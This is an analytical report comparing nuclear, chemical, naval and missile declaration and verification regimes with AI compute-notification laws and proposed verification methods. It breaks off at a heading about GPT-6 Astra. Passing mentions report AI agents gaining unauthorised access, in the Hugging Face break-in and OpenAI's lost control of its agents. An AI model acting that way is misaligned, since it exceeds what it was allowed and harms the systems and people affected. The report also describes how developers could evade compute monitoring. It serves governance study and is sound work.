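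Inspectors succeeded in disproving North Korea's declaration within months, without help from a defector. They needed access to the plant, which they had because North Korea had declared it and let them in. When the evidence led to two buildings that North Korea had not declared, the state could refuse access, and it chose to leave the treaty rather than open them.

### Correct and complete declarations

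In nuclear safeguards, a declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing the state had to include. If a state declares 100 kg of uranium at one plant and has exactly 100 kg there, its declaration is correct. But if it has another 20 kg in a warehouse it has not mentioned, the declaration is still incomplete, and inspectors cannot discover this by weighing the uranium at the plant.

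North Korea's declaration failed on both counts. Its account of the work at the plant was false, and it very probably left out plutonium.

Inspectors can test correctness by comparing the declaration with what they measure. To test completeness, they need other evidence, such as satellite images, records of trade in equipment, intelligence from other governments, or traces that should not be there. They can never quite prove a declaration complete, though a single omitted item proves it incomplete. Before 1991 the agency mostly checked correctness.

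Verifying the nuclear material a state has declared does not establish that the state has declared everything. In its 2007 report on Iran, the IAEA said it was able to verify that Iran had not diverted any declared nuclear material, but could not provide assurances that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that sign an additional protocol give the agency rights beyond those in their safeguards agreements. The reform took most of the decade, and the first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history written for the US Department of Energy in 2010, covers only 1991 to 1996. According to the IAEA, the main aim was to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

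Under the older agreements, a state mostly reports places that hold nuclear material or soon will. The protocol also requires it to report much of the industry around them, including uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its plans for the next ten years. A government that wants to hide an enrichment plant therefore also has to hide the workshop that makes its centrifuge parts, or explain where the parts went.

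The protocol also gives inspectors broader access. They can normally visit any of these places with 24 hours' notice, and any building on a declared nuclear site with as little as two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can take samples at other locations to look for traces of undeclared work. The state may protect sensitive information. If it cannot provide access to an undeclared location, it must try to satisfy the agency some other way.

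An Additional Protocol is voluntary unless the state has agreed to it in some other way. Most states have accepted one, but a state that intends to hide something has reason not to. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006. It did so again under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, but stopped in February 2021. Iran's parliament has never ratified the protocol.

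### Iran's declarations in late 2026

Iran stopped applying the revised Code 3.1 again in February 2021. The IAEA describes it as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the code. As a result, the agency has not received early design information for several new reactors that Iran has publicly announced, so inspectors cannot check the plans. The agency learned of the reactors partly from the website of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which published their chosen locations in June 2023.

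The larger gap opened in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month. Iran has 22 declared facilities and one smaller declared location. In the year to June 2026 it sent no information about the condition of the bombed facilities, and inspectors have had regular access only to the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

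According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA cannot locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. These figures are estimates for the eve of the bombing. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the work of reaching that level is already done at 60 per cent. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The 60 per cent material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

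According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency on 12 June 2025, the same day the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The declaration gave them the plant's name and city, but they still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a November 2026 agency report seen by The Times of Israel (*UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

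On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes council action as unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action there. The agency has not found that Iran diverted any material, but it wrote in the November report that it could not rule out diversion of declared material. That is a worse position than in 2007, when it could still confirm that Iran had not diverted the material it had declared.

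Iran argues that it cannot apply ordinary safeguards while the United States threatens further attacks, and that it cannot provide safe access to bombed buildings. In a note published by the Iranian news agency Mehr, Iran's mission in Vienna adds that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Iran's case has some substance, since the agency itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because of the danger, and the bombing resumed in February 2026. France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspectors from entering the damaged sites, although the United States had bombed those sites itself.

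Iran could send a written account of its uranium without anyone entering a tunnel, so the danger does not explain why it has not sent one. In February 2026 the IAEA also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information at an office in Tehran rather than at the site, but had still not done so by June.

Iran may be hard to persuade to declare new facilities, because a declaration also reveals their location to potential attackers. Seven of the facilities damaged in the June 2025 attacks were declared sites that held nuclear material. Iran had already cited the risk of attack as its reason for building Fordow, and other governments may also conclude that declaring a site puts it at risk. The IAEA promises confidentiality, but once its inspectors know a location, its member states may learn it too.

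Without declarations or access, the IAEA studies commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan in early 2026. In November the US State Department offered $20 million and possible relocation to people with information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer appalling and suggested it could tempt the agency's inspectors to spy for the United States.

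## Warship tonnage and missile launches: notices that rivals could and could not check

Chemical and nuclear inspectors visit sites to check what has been declared, but rival governments have also exchanged notices without inspections. In the 1930s the naval powers told one another the weight of each battleship they planned. Germany understated the weight of its largest battleships, and Britain could not prove it. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have warned each other before launching long-range missiles, and they have continued to do so after every treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons ended.

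### Advance notice of new warships

The 1936 London Naval Treaty between the United States, France and Britain limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required each government to tell the others about new warships before building them. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, each government sent its building programme in the first four months of the year. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, the first stage of building the hull, it had to supply 15 details, including the ship's tonnage, dimensions, speed and guns. If it made an important change to the design in the meantime, it had to report the change and wait another four months before laying the keel. Within a month of completing the ship, it had to send the details again.

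The tonnage in these notices was the ship's "standard displacement", its weight with crew, guns, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons on 20 July 1937 that advance notification was "a new feature in a naval treaty" (Hansard, 1937). He hoped it would reduce suspicion and surprise, because a step causes more alarm when a government takes it without warning. In answer to the objection that governments might hold back part of their plans, he said that "we must assume in this Treaty that nations will behave honourably". The bill he was introducing gave the Admiralty, which ran the navy, power to enter any British shipyard to obtain information, but the treaty's notification rules gave it no such power abroad.

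Japan had walked out of the negotiations and had no obligation to share information. The Soviet Union, which joined through a separate agreement with Britain, therefore did not have to report ships that it built and kept in the Far East.

Germany had been exchanging naval information with Britain since 1935, when it agreed to limit its fleet to a percentage of Britain's. When asked in Parliament that July about German shipbuilding, the minister responsible for the navy said that "all my information has been derived from the German Government" (Hansard (1935)). A second Anglo-German agreement, signed on 17 July 1937 and in force from 4 November, followed the London treaty's rules on ship size and information exchange, with some changes.

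### The battleship Bismarck

Germany told Britain that the Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons. A German navy note of 18 February 1938, which American prosecutors later used at Nuremberg, listed the real figures beside the notified ones. The table uses the Nuremberg Trials Project's copy, *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*.

| Ship | Tonnage notified | Actual tonnage | Draught notified | Actual draught |
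|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst | 26,000 | 31,300 | 7.50 m | 8.55 m |
| Bismarck (then "F") | 35,000 | 41,700 | 7.90 m | 8.69 m |
| "H", a planned ship | 43,000, 45,000 or 46,850 | 56,200 | 7.85 to 8.40 m | 9.60 m |

The Bismarck was therefore 6,700 tons, or 19 per cent, heavier than the notified figure. A technical table on NavWeaps gives almost the same weight, 41,673 tons. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives a higher figure, equivalent to about 43,300 tons.

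For the planned ship, officials listed three possible false weights, each with a matching draught. They advised against declaring a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race. An accurate notice for the Bismarck would also have revealed that it was well above the 35,000-ton limit.

Britain had no right to send anyone into a German shipyard. An observer outside could estimate a ship's length and beam (its width), and Germany seems to have reported these truthfully. The German naval attaché gave the Scharnhorst's as 226 by 30 metres in November 1935, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), and the internal note has the same figures. Germany gave false figures for the weight and the draught (the depth of hull below the waterline). Nobody can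 see the draught until the ship is afloat.

The false draught made the false weight more believable. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces, so

W = 1.025 × L × B × T × C

where W is the weight in metric tonnes, L, B and T are the length, beam and draught in metres, and C is the share of a box of those dimensions that the hull fills. For the real Bismarck, C was about 0.55. The notified figures imply about 0.51, which would mean a rather slender battleship, though not an impossible one. A British designer who guessed the right C but trusted the German draught would have calculated about 37,900 tons, only 8 per cent above the notified weight.

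Fuel made a ship's true standard displacement harder to establish, even after launch. A British official naval history, on ibiblio, puts the weight of a warship leaving port at 20 to 30 per cent above its standard displacement. A battleship with a true standard displacement of 35,000 tons would have weighed 42,000 to 45,500 tons on leaving port. An agent who learned that the Bismarck weighed 42,000 tons in harbour would still have needed to know how much fuel it carried before calling the notice false.

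British experts also found an innocent explanation for the odd dimensions. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned popular history, the head of warship design thought the broad beam and shallow draught suited a ship meant for the Baltic, where its enemy would be the Soviet Union. Others were more suspicious, as the title of Maiolo's history of the Admiralty's technical intelligence, *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (1996), suggests. But they had no proof, and an accusation could have ended the agreement. When an MP asked Sir Samuel Hoare, Cooper's predecessor, in February 1937 whether the information from foreign governments was generally reliable, he replied, "Yes, Sir, I think so" (Hansard).

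The notice due on completion might have given Britain another chance to compare the figures, but Germany ended the exchange in April 1939, two months after launching the Bismarck and 16 months before the ship entered service. The German government wrote that the obligation depended on "open confidence" between the two countries (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). A few days later an Admiralty spokesman assured Parliament that Britain had received particulars of all the latest German ships (Hansard (1939)), but he could not vouch for the accuracy of those particulars.

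A newspaper report in January 1940, Papers Past's *Third Launched?*, still gave the Bismarck and its sister ship Tirpitz as 35,000 tons each. More than a year after British forces sank the Bismarck, the US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942), an identification sheet from August 1942, gave 41,500 tons, which was very close to the truth.

### Notice of missile launches

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. At the start, a test can look much like an attack. A missile fired from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, so officers have only minutes to decide whether a launch is a test or an attack.

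*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the superpowers' gradual agreements on launch notices from the hotline of 1963. A 1971 agreement required each side to announce launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. A 1972 agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous areas at sea, but these did not have to mention a missile. Under the agreement of 31 May 1988, each side must announce every launch of an intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched long-range missile, even one that stays above its own territory.

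The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow at least 24 hours before the launch. It gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and is valid for four days. For a submarine launch, the sender names only a general area of sea, so it doesn't have to reveal the submarine's exact position. The agreement has no end date.

### How each side checks the notice

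Early-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after takeoff, so officers learn when and where it was launched. Radar then tracks the missile as it climbs. Once the engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, so computers can use its position and speed to estimate where it will fall.

Suppose Russia announces on Monday that it will fire one missile from Plesetsk, in its north-west, at its test range in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast. On Wednesday American satellites detect one launch at Plesetsk, and the missile's path leads to Kamchatka. The Americans have checked every important part of the notice themselves. If they saw five launches, or a path towards Alaska, the event would not match the notice. They would also know at once if Russia launched a missile without notice.

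Advance notice of a missile launch is useful even to a state that would detect the launch anyway. Satellites detect a launch's heat but not its purpose, and by the time radar operators have a reliable path for the missile, much of the time for a decision has gone. With a notice, officers expect the launch and can compare it with what they were told. The sender gains at least as much, because it would suffer if the other side mistook a test for an attack and fired back.

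In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American missiles launched from a submarine. By most accounts, Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar officers. A launch notice is useful only if it reaches the people who detect the launch.

The mistake increased American interest in helping Russia get accurate warning of missile launches. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from both countries' early-warning systems around the clock. They never built it, because of arguments over missile defence, funding, liability and tax.

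Launch notices can also mislead. Since 2005, an agreement has required India and Pakistan to notify each other of ballistic missile tests 72 hours before a five-day launch window opens. One notice can cover several launches, which Alberque and colleagues say could raise fears of a surprise attack under cover of a test. The agreement also omits cruise missiles, which fly under power like aircraft. In March 2022 India accidentally launched one that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace, and acknowledged it only 48 hours later.

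### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to many more countries. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and of space rockets, which use much of the same technology. Each notice includes the general class of missile or rocket, the planned launch period, the launch area and the direction. Unlike the 1988 agreement, the Code's notice clause does not require an area of impact or a minimum number of hours' notice. Members also exchange yearly information on their launches, test sites and policies.

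Alberque and colleagues give the Code's membership as 145 states in one place and 154 in another. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined, so the Code does not cover several of the countries whose launches cause the most alarm.

Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States agreed in 2010 to announce commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Members keep the notices confidential, so the public cannot judge compliance. Russia and the United States can check the notices with their satellites, but most members have no such satellites and must take the notices on trust. In 1999 Russia had proposed a different scheme, in which an international centre would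 detect launches and inform every member. The proposal failed, partly because Russia meant it as an alternative to American missile defence.

China has worried that notices of its missile tests would help other countries gather intelligence, for instance by placing ships and aircraft to watch. But before it fired an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, it informed several countries, including the United States, which no agreement required it to notify.

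### New START's notifications and their end

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads and required it to notify the other whenever it moved a weapon. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, told Michigan Public (2026) that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's 15 years. Russia stopped taking part in early 2023, so most must date from the first 12 years, an average of nearly six a day.

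Satellites can show some movements of missiles and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. New START therefore combined the notices with regular data exchanges and short-notice inspections, as the IAEA combines declarations with visits. An inspector could check a missile at its base against its entry in the data.

On 21 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. From 1 June the United States stopped sending data on the status and location of its missiles and launchers. The data exchange had therefore already broken down when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal duty to resume it. Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally answered. Days after the expiry, the Russian foreign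 minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

The launch notices continued. In June 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia would not send New START notifications but would keep sending those under the 1988 agreement, according to BSS (2023). In November 2024 Russia even warned the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning assured Washington that it was not the target.

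Alberque and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that both sides were still complying, mainly because neither had accused the other of a breach. For launches, this is fairly good evidence, since either country would probably notice a missile launch that the other had not announced. In the 1930s, a lack of accusations was only weak evidence of compliance, because Britain could not weigh a German battleship. The European Commission similarly cannot directly observe the compute total that a developer reports to it.

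Lavrov's promise about warheads, like the German tonnage, was hard for rivals to check. An assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Without inspections, the United States could not be more definite.

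## How AI notification rules compare with arms control declarations

No AI rule has a means of verification as good as the satellites and radar used to verify missile launch notices. The table compares four AI rules with three arms control arrangements on the six parts of a notification rule. The row for Order 14110 includes details from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The launch notices are those under the 1988 agreement.

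| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, or has passed it | Two weeks | Compute estimate and method | European Commission | Requests for information, model evaluations, tips | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months; large cluster | Four dates a year | Planned activities, then answers on security and tests | Commerce Department | Comparing cluster reports with run reports | None in the order itself |
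| California, SB 53 | Release; critical safety incident; internal risk assessment | By release; 15 days; normally every three months | Risk summaries; short incident account | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Whistleblowers, tips | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | By release; 72 hours for incidents | Much as in California, plus company details | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | State research centre, with no right to unreleased models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
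| Chemical weapons treaty | Joining; making listed chemicals above set amounts | 30 days after joining; before and after each year's production | Weapons, sites, amounts | OPCW | Routine and challenge inspections | Loss of vote, as for Syria |
| Nuclear safeguards | Decision to build a plant; changes in nuclear material | As soon as the state decides to build | Plant design; amounts and places of material | IAEA | Inspections, samples, satellite images, intelligence | Report to the Security Council |
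| Launch notices | Planned launch of a long-range missile | 24 hours before | Date, launch area, impact area | The other government | Satellites and radar | None |

### Thresholds, early notice and secrecy

The Chemical Weapons Convention's tonnages and the AI laws' compute thresholds both determine what must be reported, but the convention sets lower amounts for more dangerous chemicals, while the AI laws mostly apply one number to every model. A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, whereas a tonne of thiodiglycol makes about as much mustard agent now as it did in 1997.

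Most of the rules in the table require advance notice. The exceptions are California and New York, where a developer can start and finish a training run without telling any official.

All the recipients promise some confidentiality, but they differ in who can see the reports. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for the list of declared plants, so a state's rivals can see part of what it reports. Officials who receive an AI company's report may share it with other officials, but the company's competitors and foreign governments normally can't see it.

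### Who reports, and who can punish

AI developers report to a regulator with legal power over them. States report to each other, or to an international body that they have set up and can defy. The chemical treaty uses both arrangements. Companies send figures to their own government, which sends them to The Hague. The AI rules require only the first kind of report. If a Californian company tells the Office of Emergency Services about an internal model, the Chinese government learns nothing and has no more reason than before to trust American developers. This matters if governments hope that rivals will take precautions together, but not if California only wants to know what companies on its own territory are doing.

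A regulator can compel a company in ways that inspectors cannot compel a state. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI and learned how often it had lost control of its agents, although the company withheld details. The IAEA could only ask North Korea to open two suspicious buildings, and North Korea responded by announcing that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company can escape a law only by leaving the market, and a court can enforce a fine against it.

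The penalties for a state that breaks its obligations depend on other governments. Assad kept his hidden munitions after Syria lost its vote, and Russia and China can veto any Security Council action against Iran. But states can also face far worse than a fine, such as sanctions that damage a whole economy. Companies therefore face smaller but more certain penalties, provided that somebody discovers the violation.

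Neither side is penalized for failing to send a launch notice, but both still send them because a notice also protects the sender. An AI developer that tells a regulator about a training run gets no comparable protection and has to answer the regulator's questions.

### Few inspectors and little independent detection

All the arms control arrangements in the table give someone a way to contradict a false declaration. The AI rules depend mostly on tips and on documents that the developer writes. The Illinois auditors will come closest to inspectors, but they will work for the company and send the state a redacted report.

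*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, while weaker ones, such as the IAEA's safeguards before the reforms of the 1990s, did fail. The record would not include violations that nobody found, so the comparison between strong and weak systems is more informative than the lack of known failures. The present AI rules resemble the weak systems.

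Baker nevertheless finds some encouragement for AI in this history, because every strong nuclear system followed a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete AI system early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly. But governments strengthened nuclear safeguards largely because Iraq's secret programme had come close to producing a bomb, and it would be unwise to wait for a similar scare before strengthening AI rules.

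### A compute figure describes something that is over

Arms inspectors can weigh uranium, sample a tank of mustard agent or count bombs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat against objective standards, and that no equivalent measurements exist for predicting harm from AI.

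Training compute measures a physical process. The chips consume electricity during training, but afterward they look as they did before and can start another job within minutes. The finished model is a file whose size shows how many parameters it has, but not how many operations the developer used to set them. The best evidence of training compute is in logs, electricity records and chip purchases, and the developer holds most of it.

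North Korea's false declaration was detected because plutonium leaves residues that change at a known rate. A training run leaves no such residue by itself, so much of the research on checking AI declarations is about ways to make training runs produce similar evidence.

### Making the chips keep a record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system with three parts.

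1. Software built into each AI chip would interrupt it at random moments and save a copy of the part of the model then in its memory. It would also store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy. The owner could not prepare a false copy in time, because the moments are random.
2. The developer would keep a transcript of every large run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector found a fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to it. Inspectors would test the transcript without repeating the whole run, which would cost as much as the original.
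3. Governments would track chips from the factory, so that inspectors knew who owned them and could pick some at random to examine.

Inspectors could determine a model's total training compute from a genuine training transcript, a figure that providers now self-report to the European Commission.

A small sample of chips would be enough to catch a large run. Suppose that a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly uses 10,000 of them for a run it has not reported. At the speed assumed in the examples for the EU rule, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 29. If each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, 95 per cent of the 10,000 will have saved one during the next 30 days. A chip picked at random from all 100,000 then has a probability q of 9.5 per cent of holding evidence. If inspectors examine n chips, the probability of missing the run is

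(1 − q)^n

This falls below 10 per cent when n reaches 24. If a developer with a million chips used the same 10,000 for the hidden run, inspectors would need 242. The number needed depends mainly on the hidden run's share of the chips.

Shavit estimated that inspectors could find a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world with about 232,000 chip checks a year, assuming ten million chips. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock of chips has since grown, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million. If nothing else changed, checking that many chips would take about 470 inspectors, which is still a modest number for a world agency.

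Chips are a bigger difficulty than staff. Many chips already sold lack the security features that the system needs, and governments may be unable to find those chips. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no simple way to tell such jobs from training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the system could verify only how the rest were used.

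### Other evidence of what a data centre did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence that states could use to check each other's large AI projects: chip records, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. This RAND working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews rather than on trials.

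Sensors make it possible to check declared training runs against a data centre's power use. If power readings imply 90 days of heavy computing and the declared runs account for only half of it, the owner has to explain the rest. The main objection, given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study has measured how often such a method would raise a false alarm. An authority that falsely accused a data centre user, such as a weather service, of hiding a training run would soon lose support.

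Researchers have begun working on finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check declared AI workloads. A hostile data centre would be a much harder case, because it would have thousands of chips and its owner could disguise the signal.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking declarations by monitoring the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. A monitor would hash and time-stamp everything that passes in or out, and the owner would later have to show that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic. Neither side would need to trust the other's chips. The method does not address undeclared data centres.

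Companies that rent out chips could provide simpler evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for them to total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Like the cloud duty in Order 14110, this would not cover developers that own their data centres.

Inspectors might check more than a compute total. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having them review large training runs for forbidden methods and examine the training data. A developer could respond by doing the forbidden research on a small secret cluster and using the monitored one only for the final training.

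Informants need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as the type of check closest to ready. The value of informants depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that some staff on a secret project would fear its results. They also consider paying informants, but acknowledge that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. The discoveries in Libya, Syria and the Soviet Union suggest that insiders will matter a great deal.

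Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could start with the methods that rely on people, and that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. No law in the table requires a developer to install any of the technical methods.

### Hidden data centres and smaller runs

All this works best on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring known facilities and less on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as violations require less compute.

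Satellites can usually identify a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because a site that size needs large cooling equipment. In one test, software that examines satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. An owner who tries to hide a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

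A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month and the American threshold of 10^26 in less than ten months. A site with 1,000 chips could pass the EU threshold in that same time while looking like an ordinary commercial building.

Records of chip sales narrow the search. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Much of the rest could probably be traced too, but perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner. Production is easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, so a tracking system started today would cover new chips much better than existing ones.

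Algorithmic progress weakens all of these methods. If better techniques halve the compute needed for a dangerous ability, governments must halve the threshold to keep covering it. The hidden run in the sampling example then needs only 5,000 chips, and inspectors would have to examine 48 chips instead of 24. Inspectors could manage a few such doublings, but the smaller run also fits into a smaller building, which is a greater problem.

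A developer can also divide the work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state could split a large training run among several innocent-looking data centres, or blur the difference between training a model and running it for users. Blurring that difference has become easier as developers rely more on training in which a model produces many answers and learns from the good ones, because producing answers looks much like ordinary use.

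Compute spent after the main training run is harder still to police. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit further training of a model beyond 10^23 FLOP. A site could use that much in about seven hours with 10,000 chips, or about three days with 1,000, so inspectors who sample chips monthly would have little chance of catching it. Once a model exists, Shavit notes, its owner can copy it without detection and run it on consumer hardware. Verifying the training total does not limit how much compute people later use to run the model.

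### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The first AI notices between rival states may concern accidents rather than training runs. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments committed to set up the channel and to hold another exchange by November. Their statements do not define an incident or specify how soon a government must report one, what the message must contain or who will receive it.

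The agreement has a recipient only in a general sense and lacks the other five parts of a notification rule. By contrast, the 1988 agreement on missile launches specifies the event, the deadline and the contents of each message. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident might be a stolen model, a break-in by an AI or a market crash.

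Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the break-in at Hugging Face had been between the US and China, it would clearly have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

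Triolo also argued that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal system, so Washington might learn of a break-in, and be able to warn Beijing, only if the company or the victim chose to report it.

The channel would be most useful if an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company, or a Chinese agent into an American one, and the victim had to decide whether it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't an attack. A message through the channel would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Satellites can check a launch notice within minutes, whereas checking an AI incident notice would require evidence such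 as the agent's logs, which the developer holds and may not want to give to a foreign power.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would be voluntary and would not reveal any particular model. After the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

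Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow, though he still saw the dialogue as a way to build some confidence. Triolo thought the channel could be useful even when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

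## Can required reports replace voluntary announcements?

Most of what the public knows about the abilities of AI models still comes from the companies that sell them. Required reports could in principle give people the same facts without the advertising, along with facts a company would rather withhold. Under present laws, though, required reports and announcements mostly contain different facts and reach different people. The SB 53 column describes the duties of large frontier developers.

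| Information | Voluntary announcement | EU notice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Nearly always | No | Not required |
| Training compute | Rarely | Yes, to the Commission | Not required |
| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Sometimes | No | Public summary by the day of release |
| Models in internal use | Rarely | Only if the company means to put the model on the EU market | Confidential summary of risks |
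| Failures | When the company chooses | Separate duty to report serious incidents | Confidential report, in most categories only after actual harm |

Announcements are generally faster and more detailed than required reports. A notice to the Commission can come earlier than an announcement, sometimes months before training starts, but it contains little more than one number.

### What OpenAI volunteered about GPT-6 Astra

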